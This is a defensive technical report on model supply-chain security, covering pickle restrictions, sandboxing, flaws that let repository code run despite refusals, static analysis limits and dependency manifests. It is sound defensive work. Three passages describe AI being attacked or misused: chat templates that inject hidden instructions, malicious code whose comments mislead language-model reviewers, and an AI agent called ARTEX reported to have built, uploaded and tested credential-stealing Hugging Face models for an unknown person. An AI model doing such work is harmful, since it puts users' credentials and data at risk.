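The process still requires some manual work. The underlying analysis tool cannot parse some newer Python syntax, does not use type information in comments and cannot detect the attributes of classes written in C. The researchers edited the source of five of the 16 libraries they tested, changing between about 10 and 100 lines in each. They also copied missing dependencies into the analysis by hand and used PyTorch's weights-only list for PyTorch's own components. Better tools could remove most of this work. A harder problem is that Python programs can add new kinds of data to an object after creating it, and the class definition may not show this.

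PickleBall cannot stop an attacker from combining permitted functions in a harmful way, although the researchers knew of no such attack. It also assumes that the library's source is trustworthy, which is a problem for the complaint classifier. The classifier's pickle refers to a function in `text_cleaning.py`, which came from the same stranger who supplied the pickle. If the bank includes that file in the analysis, PickleBall will permit the function that copies the complaints. If the bank leaves it out, the classifier gets a placeholder in place of the function and fails on the first complaint.

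### Running the exceptions in isolation

Isolation is for packages that the organisation needs but cannot convert or restrict. It limits what the code can reach, in case the code is hostile.

The bank could run the original classifier in a virtual machine with no passwords, cloud credentials or outbound network access. The process would run under an ordinary user account, with read-only access to the model's files. Administrators would install the required libraries beforehand, because the machine could not download them. A separate service would send the classifier one complaint at a time and accept only a category name from a fixed list.

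If `text_cleaning.py` then tries to contact an outside server, the connection fails. The bank should log such attempts, since a text classifier has no obvious reason to make them. Mascellino quotes Jeremy Powell, Sumo Logic's security chief, who says the most important defences now include control of outgoing traffic, network segmentation and careful handling of credentials.

Isolation doesn't make the model's answers trustworthy. The code still reads every complaint and could be written to send some to the wrong department. It could also hide information in its output, which is easier if the bank accepts free text or a confidence score with many decimal places. A container is weaker than a virtual machine because it shares the host's operating-system kernel, and a flaw in the kernel may let the code escape. Crystal Morin of the security firm Sysdig, also quoted by Mascellino, advises teams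 to check that they can detect an application starting a container with special privileges.

Some models need a network connection, for instance to search a company's documents, and each permitted connection is a possible route for stolen data. Isolation also works only where somebody has set it up. A data scientist who opens the same package in an ordinary notebook gives it access to everything the notebook can reach. The bank therefore has to make the isolated environment easy to use, or people will avoid it.

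### How many models the policy would affect

The cost of a ban depends partly on how many useful models break it. Three recent measurements give very different figures because they cover different repositories:

| Source | Repositories covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *PickleBall* | Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, March 2025 | 44.9% contained pickle |
| *DITTO* | Hugging Face repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, created July 2025 to June 2026 | 9.3% contained pickle |
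| Siddiq and colleagues | All 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories in the study | 1.74% had custom code |

The drop in pickle's measured share from 44.9% to 9.3% in a year probably overstates its decline. The first figure includes older repositories and is based on file extensions alone, which can overcount pickle. The second covers only new repositories, with extra checks on uncertain files. The figures suggest that new models use pickle much less often, but that a company will still encounter it regularly among established ones. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickles.

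Many of these models would be fairly easy to convert. *PickleBall* examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that weights-only mode would refuse. The other 84.6% used only permitted functions and classes, so a company could probably extract their weights without running unrestricted code. The 219 repositories with refused models still matter because they had 79.6 million downloads a month.

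The low figure for custom code understates the problem for companies that want language models, because text-generation models made up 64.4% of the custom-code models that Siddiq and colleagues found on Hugging Face.

Avoiding pickle may continue to get easier. Hugging Face transferred safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026 and is working with PyTorch's developers toward letting PyTorch itself save models in that format.

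### Models that need source, and files that contain templates

A model with a new architecture, or with code written for particular hardware, needs its author's source code until a library supports it. A company that bans outside source code must wait for a trusted library to support the architecture, write the code itself, or run the model as an isolated exception. Waiting may be only a small problem for a bank if an older model sorts complaints well enough, but it is a much greater burden for a research team whose job is to evaluate new models.

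A model package with all its Python removed can still contain text that a program interprets, such as a chat template. The template can contain conditions and loops, and the software that runs the model interprets them whenever it prepares a conversation. If that software lets the template reach Python's own functions, a text file can run code, as in the llama-cpp-python flaw described earlier.

Even a properly confined template can add hidden instructions to a conversation and change the model's answers. An allowlist that accepts GGUF files or JSON tokenizer settings also accepts the templates they contain. The organisation should therefore review the template or substitute its own, and use software that limits what templates can do. A later section describes a November 2026 campaign that involved GGUF files.

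Keras had a similar weakness. Digregorio and colleagues found that the JSON description in a `.keras` file could name functions from outside Keras, which Keras would run while loading the model. Version 3.9 restricted these names to trusted modules. After the researchers found a way around that restriction, Google's security team told them it no longer considered Keras's safe mode a security boundary. Even so, version 3.11.3 later fixed another flaw, in which safe mode silently had no effect on older HDF5 files. Whether a format can execute code depends on the software that loads it, so an allowlist should specify a minimum version of that software for each format.

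### When Hugging Face's libraries ignored a refusal

Many organisations enforce a ban on loader code with the `trust_remote_code` setting in Hugging Face's libraries. When it is `False`, the library should refuse to run Python from the model's repository. A model that needs its own code then fails to load, and the user has to decide whether to trust it. Several flaws disclosed in 2026 let repository code run even when the setting was `False`.

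The most serious flaw was in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) explains that a value in a model's configuration file could make the library download and run Python from an attacker's repository without alerting the user. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that the standard loading command triggered the flaw, even in organisations that followed Hugging Face's security guidance. A package with only safetensors weights and JSON could therefore have passed a strict format allowlist and still led to an attack.

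Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw. GitLab lists all earlier versions as vulnerable, but *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) gives the range as 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. Upgrading every copy older than 5.3.0 is safer.

A second flaw in Transformers affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) states that the library replaced the user's refusal with the trust setting from the model's own configuration when loading part of the model. OSV lists only version 5.2.0 as affected, so upgrading to 5.3.0 should fix both flaws.

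The third group of flaws was in Diffusers, a library for image-generation models with about seven million downloads a month. The security firm Zafran found that the library checked for custom code in one step and loaded the code in another, so the loader could run unchecked code. One variant depended on the repository changing between the two steps, which a fixed internal copy would prevent. Another worked when a user loaded the model from a local copy, so keeping models on an internal server would not have been enough. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released on May 1, 2026, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Mascellino adds that Zafran reported a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face has acknowledged, but mentions no fix.

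An organisation that combined several controls would have been less exposed to these flaws, even before anyone knew about them. If the intake process had removed the Python files, the package would have contained no code for the loader to run. Without outbound network access, Transformers could not have fetched code from a second repository. A company that relied on `trust_remote_code=False` alone had neither protection, and any machine that still runs an old version of these libraries remains vulnerable.

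## What static inspection can establish about bundled loader code

An organisation that cannot remove or replace an author's Python has to decide whether to run it, and will usually want to inspect it first. Buyers often ask whether a scanner can detect malicious loader code, but that combines three separate questions:

- Does the package contain code that could run?
- Can that code reach a sensitive operation, such as reading a password, starting a program or contacting a server?
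- Is the code malicious?

A scanner can usually establish whether code is present, but it can only approximate what the code can reach, because many details of a Python program aren't fixed until it runs. Malice depends on what the author intended and what the user agreed to, and the file may contain little evidence of either. Suppose again that `text_cleaning.py` sends a copy of every complaint to a server. This may be an ordinary logging routine if the server belongs to the bank, but the bank has lost customer data if it belongs to a stranger, and the server's address could be the only difference in the code.

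### Listing the files

A file inventory lists everything in the package, as the intake process for a format allowlist does. For loader code, it should list Python source, compiled Python and native libraries (machine code that Python can load) separately. All three can run, but most tools for analysing loader code read only source, so a reviewer should treat compiled files of either kind as unexamined.

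Some text files determine which code runs, as `MLmodel` does in the complaint classifier. In a Hugging Face repository, the `auto_map` entry in `config.json` specifies which Python classes the library imports, and these can be in a different repository. Loading a package that contains no Python can still run Python code, as the most serious Transformers flaw showed, so the bank has to read these entries too.

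### Matching text and reading syntax

Signature matching compares a file with text or byte patterns from known attacks. It is fast, works on any type of file and is good at finding copies. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a malicious loader in one repository and a nearly identical one in six others. The two loaders had different checksums, so a search for the first checksum would not have found the second loader. A pattern based on fragments they shared could probably have matched both.

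A text pattern meant to detect dangerous code misses code that does the same thing but is written differently. It also misses text that a program assembles or decodes only when it runs. And it can match harmless text, such as a comment warning about a dangerous command.

A scanner that inspects syntax trees parses the source into a tree of imports, assignments and function calls, much as Python does before it runs a program. It can then tell a call to `eval` from the word "eval" in a comment, and can usually recognise a module that the author imported under another name.

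Python's flexibility limits this method. A program can compute a module's name as it runs and then import it. The built-in function `getattr` fetches an object's attribute by a name given as text, and `exec` runs text as code. The tree shows the lookup or execution but may not show what the program looks up or executes. Code in another file can also replace a function after its module has loaded, so a call that looks harmless may run something else.

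Flagging every dynamic lookup is a poor solution. *Models Are Codes* introduced MalHug, a detection system that found 4,639 uses of potentially unsafe functions and operators in Hugging Face models and dataset scripts. `getattr` accounted for 4,231 of them (91.2%). The researchers examined its arguments and found no malicious use. In that sample, banning `getattr` would have blocked much harmless code without stopping any attack that relied on it.

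### Following calls and data

A call graph records which functions can call which others. An analyst chooses the entry points, where execution can begin, and follows the calls from there. Siddiq and colleagues used this method on their collection of about 45,000 repositories with custom code. They started from the files that the loading libraries import and used a tool called JARVIS to find what else loading could reach. Such repositories often include old files and utilities that never run when somebody loads the model, so counting weaknesses in those files would have overstated the risk.

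The result of a call-graph analysis depends heavily on the entry points. A graph that covers loading may leave out the `predict` routine, or a script that users run themselves by following the package's instructions. Code outside any function needs separate attention because Python runs it when a program imports the file.

It can be hard to tell which function a call runs. In `cleaner.prepare(text)`, the function depends on the type of `cleaner`, which Python authors often don't declare. A tool can include the `prepare` method of every class that might fit, but this adds paths that never occur. If it includes only the most likely class, it may omit the real path. Functions that a library calls on the author's behalf are similarly hard to trace unless the tool has a description of that library.

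Taint analysis follows data as well as calls. The analyst lists sources, such as passwords and environment variables, and sinks, such as functions that send web requests or start programs. The tool marks data from a source, follows it through assignments, function arguments and return values, and reports a path if the data reaches a sink. MalHug looks for theft by pairing sources such as environment variables and login names with functions that make network connections, and for remote control by pairing suspicious shell commands with functions that execute commands. It also uses signature matching for obfuscated code and other patterns that a list of functions cannot describe.

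A standard list of sources would not help much with `text_cleaning.py`, because a complaint reaches the code as an ordinary string. The bank would have to tell the tool that the argument containing the complaint is sensitive.

Taint analysis also can't follow data through calls that are missing from the call graph. It can lose track of data that passes through a file, a database or a native library, or that the program stores under a name it computes. A tool that is too cautious produces false alarms. If it treats a whole dictionary as secret because one entry is a password, it will report paths that carry nothing secret. The bank should choose a tool that also lists the calls it could not resolve, because without that list a reviewer can't tell a simple loader from one that the tool failed to follow.

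### From a sensitive operation to a judgement of malice

Finding a path to the network does not establish the code's purpose. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, point out that the same function can be benign or malicious depending on its arguments and effects. A program may read details of a computer's processor to choose the fastest calculation, or to profile the machine before an attack.

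Watching the code run doesn't remove this difficulty. Ali and Case cite an earlier system by Casey and colleagues that recorded what models did while loading and flagged suspicious requests to the operating system, such as opening a network connection or starting a program. Of the models it flagged, 84% were false positives that had made these requests for ordinary reasons.

MalHug's researchers had to review their findings by hand because some of the dangerous code was a demonstration by other security researchers, not an attack, and did no direct harm. This distinction may not matter much to the bank. It has no reason to load a stranger's demonstration of how to take over a computer, so it can refuse the package without deciding what the author intended.

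Security weaknesses should be assessed separately from malicious code. Siddiq and colleagues searched loader code for "security smells", patterns that may indicate a vulnerability, such as use of the outdated hash function MD5. These patterns may result from carelessness rather than malice, so counting them is a poor way to estimate how many packages are malicious. A careless loader may still be unsuitable for handling customer data.

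### What Rice's theorem rules out

Better tools can narrow these gaps, but no tool can close all of them because of Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Every program computes a partial function from inputs to outputs, where "partial" means that the program may run forever on some inputs. Suppose *C* is a set of partial functions, and some programs compute functions in *C* while others don't. Then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the function it computes is in *C*.

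The theorem concerns only what a program computes. A tool can always check properties of the program's text, such as whether a file contains the word `socket`.

A similar argument covers actions such as opening a network connection. A loader might run a calculation that doesn't use the network, then open a connection only if the calculation finishes. A tool that could always tell whether such a loader opens a connection could therefore tell whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

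The theorem rules out a tool that always finishes and is right about every program, but it allows one that proves many programs safe and answers "unknown" for the others. An organisation that rejects everything in the "unknown" group will refuse some harmless loaders but admit no dangerous ones, provided that the tool's proofs are correct and its assumptions about Python hold. Bandit, Semgrep and similar tools only look for likely problems, so an empty report from one of them does not prove that the code is safe.

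Another option is to restrict what authors can write. If a loader may contain only a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations on plain numbers, with no imports or unbounded loops, a tool can check every operation. A tool can do the same for a computation graph limited to a small set of harmless operators.

Rice's theorem also assumes that a program has unlimited time and memory. The bank can run a loader in a sandbox to find out whether it opens a connection within ten seconds on one particular input.

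### Three harmless loaders

How much a reviewer can conclude depends on how the author wrote the code. This loader only does arithmetic:

```python
def scale_scores(scores, factor):
    return [score * factor for score in scores]
```

The file contains code, but importing it only defines a function. The function imports nothing, opens no files and contacts no server. If `scores` is a list of ordinary numbers and `factor` is a number, static inspection can prove that the function only multiplies them.

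Inspection can establish only that the function is safe for plain numbers, because Python lets a class define its own multiplication. An object from a hostile pickle could run its own code when the function applies `*` to it. The bank has to check separately that the function will receive only plain numbers, or add a line that rejects anything else.

The next loader downloads weights, and its author explains this in the package's description:

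```python
from huggingface_hub import hf_hub_download

def fetch_weights():
    return hf_hub_download(
        repo_id="example-bank/complaints",
        filename="weights.safetensors",
        revision="v4",
    )
```

A reviewer can conclude that this function contacts Hugging Face, requests one named file from one named repository and returns the location of the stored copy without opening the file. This behaviour matches the description, and nothing in the code suggests malice. A rule against all network access would still block the function, which may be reasonable if the bank wants to keep every model file on its own servers.

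The loader's source doesn't show which files the label `v4` points to. The repository's owner can move the label to different files, so the bank would need to name an exact revision to be sure of receiving the weights it reviewed. The source also doesn't show that the library may send the user's saved Hugging Face access token with the request. A taint analysis that followed the data into the library could correctly report that a credential goes to the network, even though the program is behaving as it should.

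The last loader chooses a module from a configuration value:

```python
import importlib
import json

def load_cleaner(config_path):
    with open(config_path) as file:
        config = json.load(file)
    module = importlib.import_module(config["cleaner"])
    return module.clean
```

A reviewer can conclude from this file alone that the function reads a configuration file and imports whatever module is specified there. Importing a module runs its code, so the reviewer can't tell which operations the loader could perform. That isn't evidence of malice, since programs often choose components this way, but a tool that passes the loader because it contains no forbidden call gives the wrong result.

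The reviewer can also read the configuration and, if it names `text_cleaning`, inspect `text_cleaning.py`. The verdict then covers the loader, the configuration and that module, so the bank should repeat the inspection if any of them changes. The author could also replace the free choice of module with a short list of permitted ones, which would let a tool examine them all.

### Evidence from public model hubs

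MalHug is the closest large-scale test of these methods. It ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside the financial technology company Ant Group and examined 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets. It did not analyse the Python modules that build models. The nearest equivalent in the study is the dataset loading script, a Python file that prepares a dataset. Hugging Face's library ran these scripts by default at the time.

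| What MalHug examined | Number | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset loading scripts | 6,578 | 9 |
| Model repositories | 705,991 | 91, of which 76 used pickle variants and 15 used Keras Lambda layers |

About one in 730 loading scripts was malicious. One malicious script stole passwords and cookies from Chrome, and another sent details of the user's system and running programs to an outside server. Both contain the kind of path from private data to the network that taint analysis is meant to find.

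The study gives no error rates, because the researchers had no reliable labelled dataset to test against. Their manual review should have removed most false positives, but they could not count the malicious scripts that MalHug missed. They also reported no models that used obfuscation to evade static analysis, but this is weak evidence that such models were rare, since a static tool would have had difficulty finding them.

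Ali and Case ran the models instead of inspecting them statically. Their system, ModelShield, loads a model, submits artificial input and records the requests the model makes to the operating system. It also tracks which step of loading or use caused each request, so that normal activity by the machine-learning library doesn't count against the model. ModelShield reports a model only if it observes a harmful action.

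They scanned 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three hubs between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Static scanners caught very different shares of the 41:

| Scanner | Share of the 41 models detected |
|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% |
| Picklescan | 56% |
| Fickling | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 93% |

These shares probably overstate the static scanners' performance in one respect and understate it in another. The 41 are models that ModelShield caught, so the count omits any model that evaded every tool. But a static scanner may also detect code that never ran during the test, and the comparison doesn't count those detections. Ali and Case themselves say that static analysis remains necessary for such code.

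The figures are only indirect evidence about loader code, because ModelShield starts from a model file in one of 36 formats and most of the static scanners in the table do not read Python source.

ModelShield, which runs each model, took a median of 12.3 seconds per model and finished 90% of its scans within 35.5 seconds, so a company could reasonably use it alongside static inspection. Scanning speed matters most when a new attack is circulating. One malicious model that gave an outsider control of the user's machine had gone undetected for three days and been downloaded 108 times before ModelShield found it.

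### Language models as code reviewers

A language model is a promising tool for judging the purpose of a package's code because it can read the parts of the package that older tools ignore. It can compare the description with the code, detect that a function does something its name doesn't suggest, and trace a configuration value to the module it selects.

Research on ordinary Python packages gives some idea of the accuracy. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) asked several language models to classify packages as malicious or safe. It measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged packages that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious packages that the model flags):

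F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, depending on the model. The models caught most malicious packages but often flagged safe ones too. If a model caught 90% of malicious packages and had an F1 of 0.40, its precision would be about 26%, so about three of every four packages it flagged would be safe.

The study also tested whether the models could find the lines that made a package malicious, using 47 types of indicator. The models did worse on longer packages, and model size, the amount of text a model could read at once, the wording of the instructions and the randomness setting made no meaningful difference. This is a problem for loader code, because a file that defines a new network architecture can be long. Language models have improved quickly since the paper appeared in February, and newer ones may do much better.

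False positives are easy to overlook in this research. *MalTotal* (2026), a paper on finding malicious code in large numbers of repositories, began with a pilot study of 50 malicious samples in each of five programming languages. The pilot included no harmless samples because it was meant to test whether a language model could understand malicious code. A model that labeled everything malicious would have had a perfect detection rate, so the pilot can't show how often the model would mislabel a harmless package.

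An attacker also controls much of what a language model reads, including the comments, function names and description, and can use them to make theft look like routine maintenance. Like a simpler tool, a language model can't inspect code that the loader will download later. But it can report that the loader runs whatever a server sends, which should be enough for the bank to refuse the loader.

Ali and Case use a language model more narrowly. ModelShield's verdicts come from 195 written detection patterns. The language model studies the recorded activity afterwards and suggests new patterns, and people review each suggestion before adding it. A mistake by the language model therefore takes up some of a reviewer's time but doesn't block anyone's package.

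### The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026

On May 7, 2026, HiddenLayer identified malicious code in a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added instructions to download the repository and run one of its files. The repository's `loader.py` began with a dummy model, artificial data and false training messages. It then retrieved commands from an outside website and ran them, which installed password-stealing software on Windows computers.

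Static inspection could have established the most important facts. The Python file's source was visible and showed that the program would fetch text from the internet and execute it. The function that did this had a name suggesting an integrity check, and it hid any errors from the user. A careful reviewer would have had good reason to call the file malicious without knowing what commands it would fetch.

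Inspecting the source could not reveal the commands, because they were stored outside the repository. The attacker could change them without changing the repository, so a clean analysis of one day's download would not have applied to the next day's. An exact copy of the repository on the bank's own server would have had the same problem.

Some automated methods could easily have missed `loader.py`. Users ran the file themselves, so a call graph that starts from the modules Hugging Face's library imports may not include it, and the setting that blocks remote code would not have stopped it. A test on a Linux machine could have recorded the request to the website but not the theft, because the later stages worked only on Windows. The password stealer also checked for signs that it was running in a virtual machine.

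The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. 657 of the accounts that liked the repository had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

### The repository without weights of November 2026

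On November 24, 2026, JFrog's researchers found a new Hugging Face account publishing malicious models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises their report. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the models for an unidentified person. The agent ran its first test on its own machine and exposed its own credentials.

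The earlier of the two main repositories was labeled as a version of the language model Llama. Its configuration pointed the loading library to the attacker's Python modules, so a user who allowed remote code would have run them before the library read any weights. The repository also contained malicious pickles and a malicious chat template, which gave scanners several chances to detect it.

Five hours later, the same account published a repository that had malicious Python modules but no weights. It contained no pickle files for Hugging Face's pickle scanner to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning.

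A file inventory would have shown that the package, though presented as a model, contained only code and supporting files. But missing weights are too common to establish that a package is malicious. In MalHug's sample, 133,058 of the 705,991 model repositories (19%) contained only a description and a settings file. A harmless loader can also download its weights from elsewhere, as in the example above. A sensible rule would send any package with Python modules and no weights to a reviewer.

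The modules collected credentials from the machine that loaded them and sent those credentials out. MalHug has rules for detecting this kind of path, and a similar tool might well have found it in these modules if it could resolve their calls.

Judging the code by where it sent data would have been less reliable, because the stolen data went to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, a site that ordinary loader code contacts routinely. ThreatRoundup recommends that companies let their model servers download from Hugging Face but block uploads to it.

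Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories on the day they appeared, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. JFrog also published two signatures that companies can use to search their stored models for the same code. These should find copies, but an agent that can write and test a new version within hours can also change the text that the signatures match.

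## What a dependency manifest reveals and what it leaves open

Reviewing every line of `text_cleaning.py` does not cover the libraries it imports. Those libraries have the same access to the bank's data and usually contain far more code than the package itself. The dependency manifest is the main evidence of which libraries the bank will install, but it often leaves details, such as exact versions, to be chosen by the installer when it runs.

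### What the files contain

The simplest entry in `requirements.txt` is a library's name, which leaves pip, Python's standard installer, to choose the version. The author can limit the choice to a range, such as `>=1.3,<2.0`, or pin one version with `==`. An entry can also include a condition, so that pip installs the library only on certain operating systems or Python versions, and a hash, which is a checksum of the file pip should receive.

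Other lines change where pip looks for packages. An entry can give the direct address of an archive or a code repository. According to pip's *Requirements File Format*, the option `--index-url` replaces PyPI with another package index, while `--extra-index-url` adds an index to those pip already searches. The format also lets one requirements file refer to others, so a reviewer who opens only the first may miss part of the list.

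A `conda.yaml` file does a similar job for conda, an installer that can also supply Python itself. The file names package sources, which conda calls "channels". An example from Databricks has one channel, an exact Python version and a nested list of pip libraries that pins a version of scikit-learn but not of MLflow. MLflow recorded Anaconda's `defaults` channel before version 1.18 and has since recorded the community-maintained `conda-forge`, so the channel can depend on the model's age. MLflow writes both `requirements.txt` and `conda.yaml` when it logs a model, so the bank should check whichever file its serving platform uses.

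A lock file records the result of dependency resolution, in which an installer chooses versions that satisfy every library's limits. It lists both the direct dependencies and the indirect ones, which are the libraries that the requested libraries need. The Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* describes a standard format that Python's developers approved in April 2025. An entry can give a library's version, its index, the address and hash of each file, the platforms that need it, and the code repository it was published from.

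Older lock formats remain in use, and a project can contain both an older and a newer one. Pipenv's *PEP 751 pylock.toml Support* states that Pipenv, a tool for managing Python projects, uses `pylock.toml` instead of its own `Pipfile.lock` when both are present. A scanner that reads only `Pipfile.lock` could check a different list of packages from the one Pipenv installs.

### Matching names and versions against databases

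A dependency scanner usually turns the manifest into a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the components in a piece of software. It then looks up each component's name and version in databases of known vulnerabilities. *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (Benedetti, Cofano and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of requests, a library for contacting web servers. The inventory lists version 2.31.0, and an advisory covers every version below 2.32.0, so the scanner Grype reports a medium-severity vulnerability.

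A lookup in a malware database works in much the same way, but a match means that nobody should install that release. A vulnerability, by contrast, is a mistake in software that people may still want to use, and an update usually corrects it.

Both lookups work best with an exact name and version. A library that comes straight from a code repository may have no reliable version to look up. The `pylock.toml` standard forbids a version number for such an entry, because the number might not match the code.

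A match also doesn't show that the model uses the faulty part of a library. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) checked 113 reported vulnerabilities in 16 open-source projects by hand and confirmed only nine. Four of the projects were in Python, and they accounted for 28 of the reports and four of the confirmed cases. Most of the false alarms concerned code that the project never called. This is a good reason to investigate a match before rejecting a model. But a stranger's loader code needs more caution, because its author decides which functions it calls.

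### One manifest in four versions

Suppose that the complaint classifier needs scikit-learn and requests. In the first version of its manifest, the author gives only their names:

```
scikit-learn
requests
```

A scanner can detect that the package lists these two libraries as dependencies and check whether either name belongs to a known malicious project. A reviewer might also ask why a text classifier needs to contact web servers. If `requests` were missing, that would prove little, because Python's standard library can also contact them. The scanner can't determine which vulnerabilities the bank will install, because pip normally chooses the newest suitable release, and two servers that the bank sets up a week apart could run different software.

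In the second version, the author pins both libraries:

```
scikit-learn==1.3.2
requests==2.31.0
```

The scanner can now look up both versions, and it would report the flaw in `requests`. But `scikit-learn` depends on four more libraries, including NumPy, and `requests` depends on another four. The manifest lists none of these eight, so pip chooses their versions during installation. The bank can therefore receive a new release of any of them without anyone editing the manifest.

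The third version lists everything, which makes it a lock file for one platform:

```
scikit-learn==1.3.2
numpy==1.26.4
scipy==1.11.4
joblib==1.3.2
threadpoolctl==3.2.0
requests==2.31.0
certifi==2024.2.2
charset-normalizer==3.3.2
idna==3.6
urllib3==2.2.1
```

The scanner can look up all ten libraries, and new releases no longer affect the result. The files themselves can still vary, because one version of a library often comes in several files for different platforms, and another index could offer different contents under the same name and version. An attacker who controlled an index could exploit this without changing the manifest.

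The fourth version adds a hash to every entry, in this form:

```
requests==2.31.0 --hash=sha256:<checksum>
```

pip's *Secure installs* explains that one hash anywhere in the file switches on checking for the whole installation. pip then stops if a library has no hash or exact version, if a dependency is missing from the file, or if a download doesn't match. The scanner can conclude that a successful installation used only files on the list. An entry may have several hashes, in which case pip accepts any of the matching files.

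The bank can still lose this protection by accident, because pip installs the libraries without checking them if somebody removes all the hashes from the manifest. The deployment script should therefore always use `--require-hashes`. Version 26.2 of pip added `--no-require-hashes`, which makes pip check only the entries that have hashes. For entries with a direct address, pip also accepts MD5 hashes for historical reasons, although it rejects them elsewhere as too weak.

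A hash identifies a file but does not show that the file is safe. If the classifier's author created the lock file, a successful check means only that the bank received the files the author chose, and a malicious author could have chosen harmful ones.

### What the manifest leaves to the installer and the code

Indirect dependencies are the largest gap in most manifests. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation*, estimate that about 74% of Python dependencies are indirect.

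The libraries a package needs can also vary by platform. A lock file that a data scientist creates on a Windows laptop may omit a library the bank's Linux server needs. The `pylock.toml` format can cover several platforms in one file, and the installer selects the entries that apply to its own machine. A scanner that reports every entry may warn the bank about libraries its servers will never install.

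The choice of index matters most to companies with private libraries. If a manifest adds a public index to a company's private one, pip may find the same package name on both and install the public package. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a package under a private library's name, which security researchers call dependency confusion. Yu and colleagues cite an attack of this kind on PyTorch.

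Python libraries come as wheels, which are ready to install, or as source packages, which the installer must build first. Building a source package can run any code its author included, even if the model never imports the library. A hash doesn't prevent this, because the installer checks that the file matches the hash and then builds it. The pip option `--only-binary :all:` blocks source packages.

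Loader code can also import a library that the manifest doesn't list. The import fails on a clean machine but works on a server that already has the library, in whatever version is installed. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the code of 52 language models on GitHub. The repositories used about 39 packages each, whereas those with a manifest listed about 12. Part of the difference is Python's standard library, which a manifest doesn't have to list.

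An author can copy a library's source into the model package without adding a manifest entry. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) tested five inventory tools on projects that contained a copied source file, and none detected it in any of six programming languages. In the complaint classifier, such a copy would be in the `code` folder beside `text_cleaning.py`, and someone would have to inspect the source to find it.

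### How a malicious release can have a clean report

Suppose an attacker takes over the account of a developer who maintains one of the classifier's eight indirect dependencies. On Monday morning the attacker publishes a new version that steals passwords. That afternoon the bank installs the classifier from the second manifest, which pins only the direct dependencies, and pip selects the new release. The vulnerability scanner reports nothing for that library because nobody has yet published an advisory about the new version.

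The report is accurate but limited to known vulnerabilities, and the release has none. The release may even look safer than the previous one. If the older version had a minor published flaw, a rule that prefers versions without findings would move the bank from a legitimate version to a malicious one.

A malware database helps only after somebody has identified the attack, which can take JFrog up to three days. Holding back new releases for a week or two usually covers that delay, but it also postpones urgent security fixes, so the bank needs a way to make exceptions.

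Ordinary vulnerabilities can stay hidden for much longer. Liu and colleagues studied 890 vulnerabilities in packages that language models use and found a median of 56.2 months between the first affected release and public disclosure, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible accounted for 71% of the 890, so the longer delay may be due more to a few large projects than to language models.

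### How well inventory tools read Python manifests

Two tools can produce different inventories from the same project. Yu and colleagues compared four tools on 7,876 open-source repositories, including 535 in Python, and found that most pairs of inventories differed substantially. Only 46% of the entries in `requirements.txt` files had an exact version. Trivy and Syft, two widely used free tools, omitted the rest without warning.

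The researchers also tested the tools against a simulated pip installation. Precision here is the share of reported libraries that pip would install in the exact version reported, and recall is the share of pip's list that the tool found.

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Syft | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| GitHub Dependency Graph | 0.13 | 0.08 |

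Microsoft's tool did best because it queries the package index for indirect dependencies, while the others mostly list what is in the file. These were 2023 versions, but the main weakness remains. Reichmann and colleagues tested much newer releases of Syft and Trivy, and both failed every test of a Python manifest except the one with a pinned version. The tools' developers reasonably chose not to guess a version that the manifest's author left open, but the bank could wrongly conclude from the resulting short inventory that the package has few dependencies.

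Inventory tools also make errors when they guess. *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (Cofano, Benedetti and Dell'Amico, 2024) tested four of them on each of 12 small projects, created with the same dependencies but different packaging tools. Syft treated a minimum version as the exact version, so it would record `>=1.3` as 1.3 even if pip would install a much newer release. The tools could also miss a requirements file with an unusual name. For one project with neither a requirements file nor a lock file, the inventory was empty. The tools gave no warning when they couldn't guarantee a complete result.

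An inventory can also list libraries that are never installed. Benedetti and colleagues ran five inventory tools on 1,000 packages from PyPI, passed the results to the vulnerability scanner Grype, and compared its findings with those for a real installation. On average, 75% of the listed libraries were never installed, because the tools had read files that pip doesn't use. With inventories from cdxgen, the most accurate of the five, Grype raised 978 false alarms and missed five real vulnerabilities. The researchers then modified pip to produce the inventory itself, which reduced the false alarms to 47 and the missed vulnerabilities to three.

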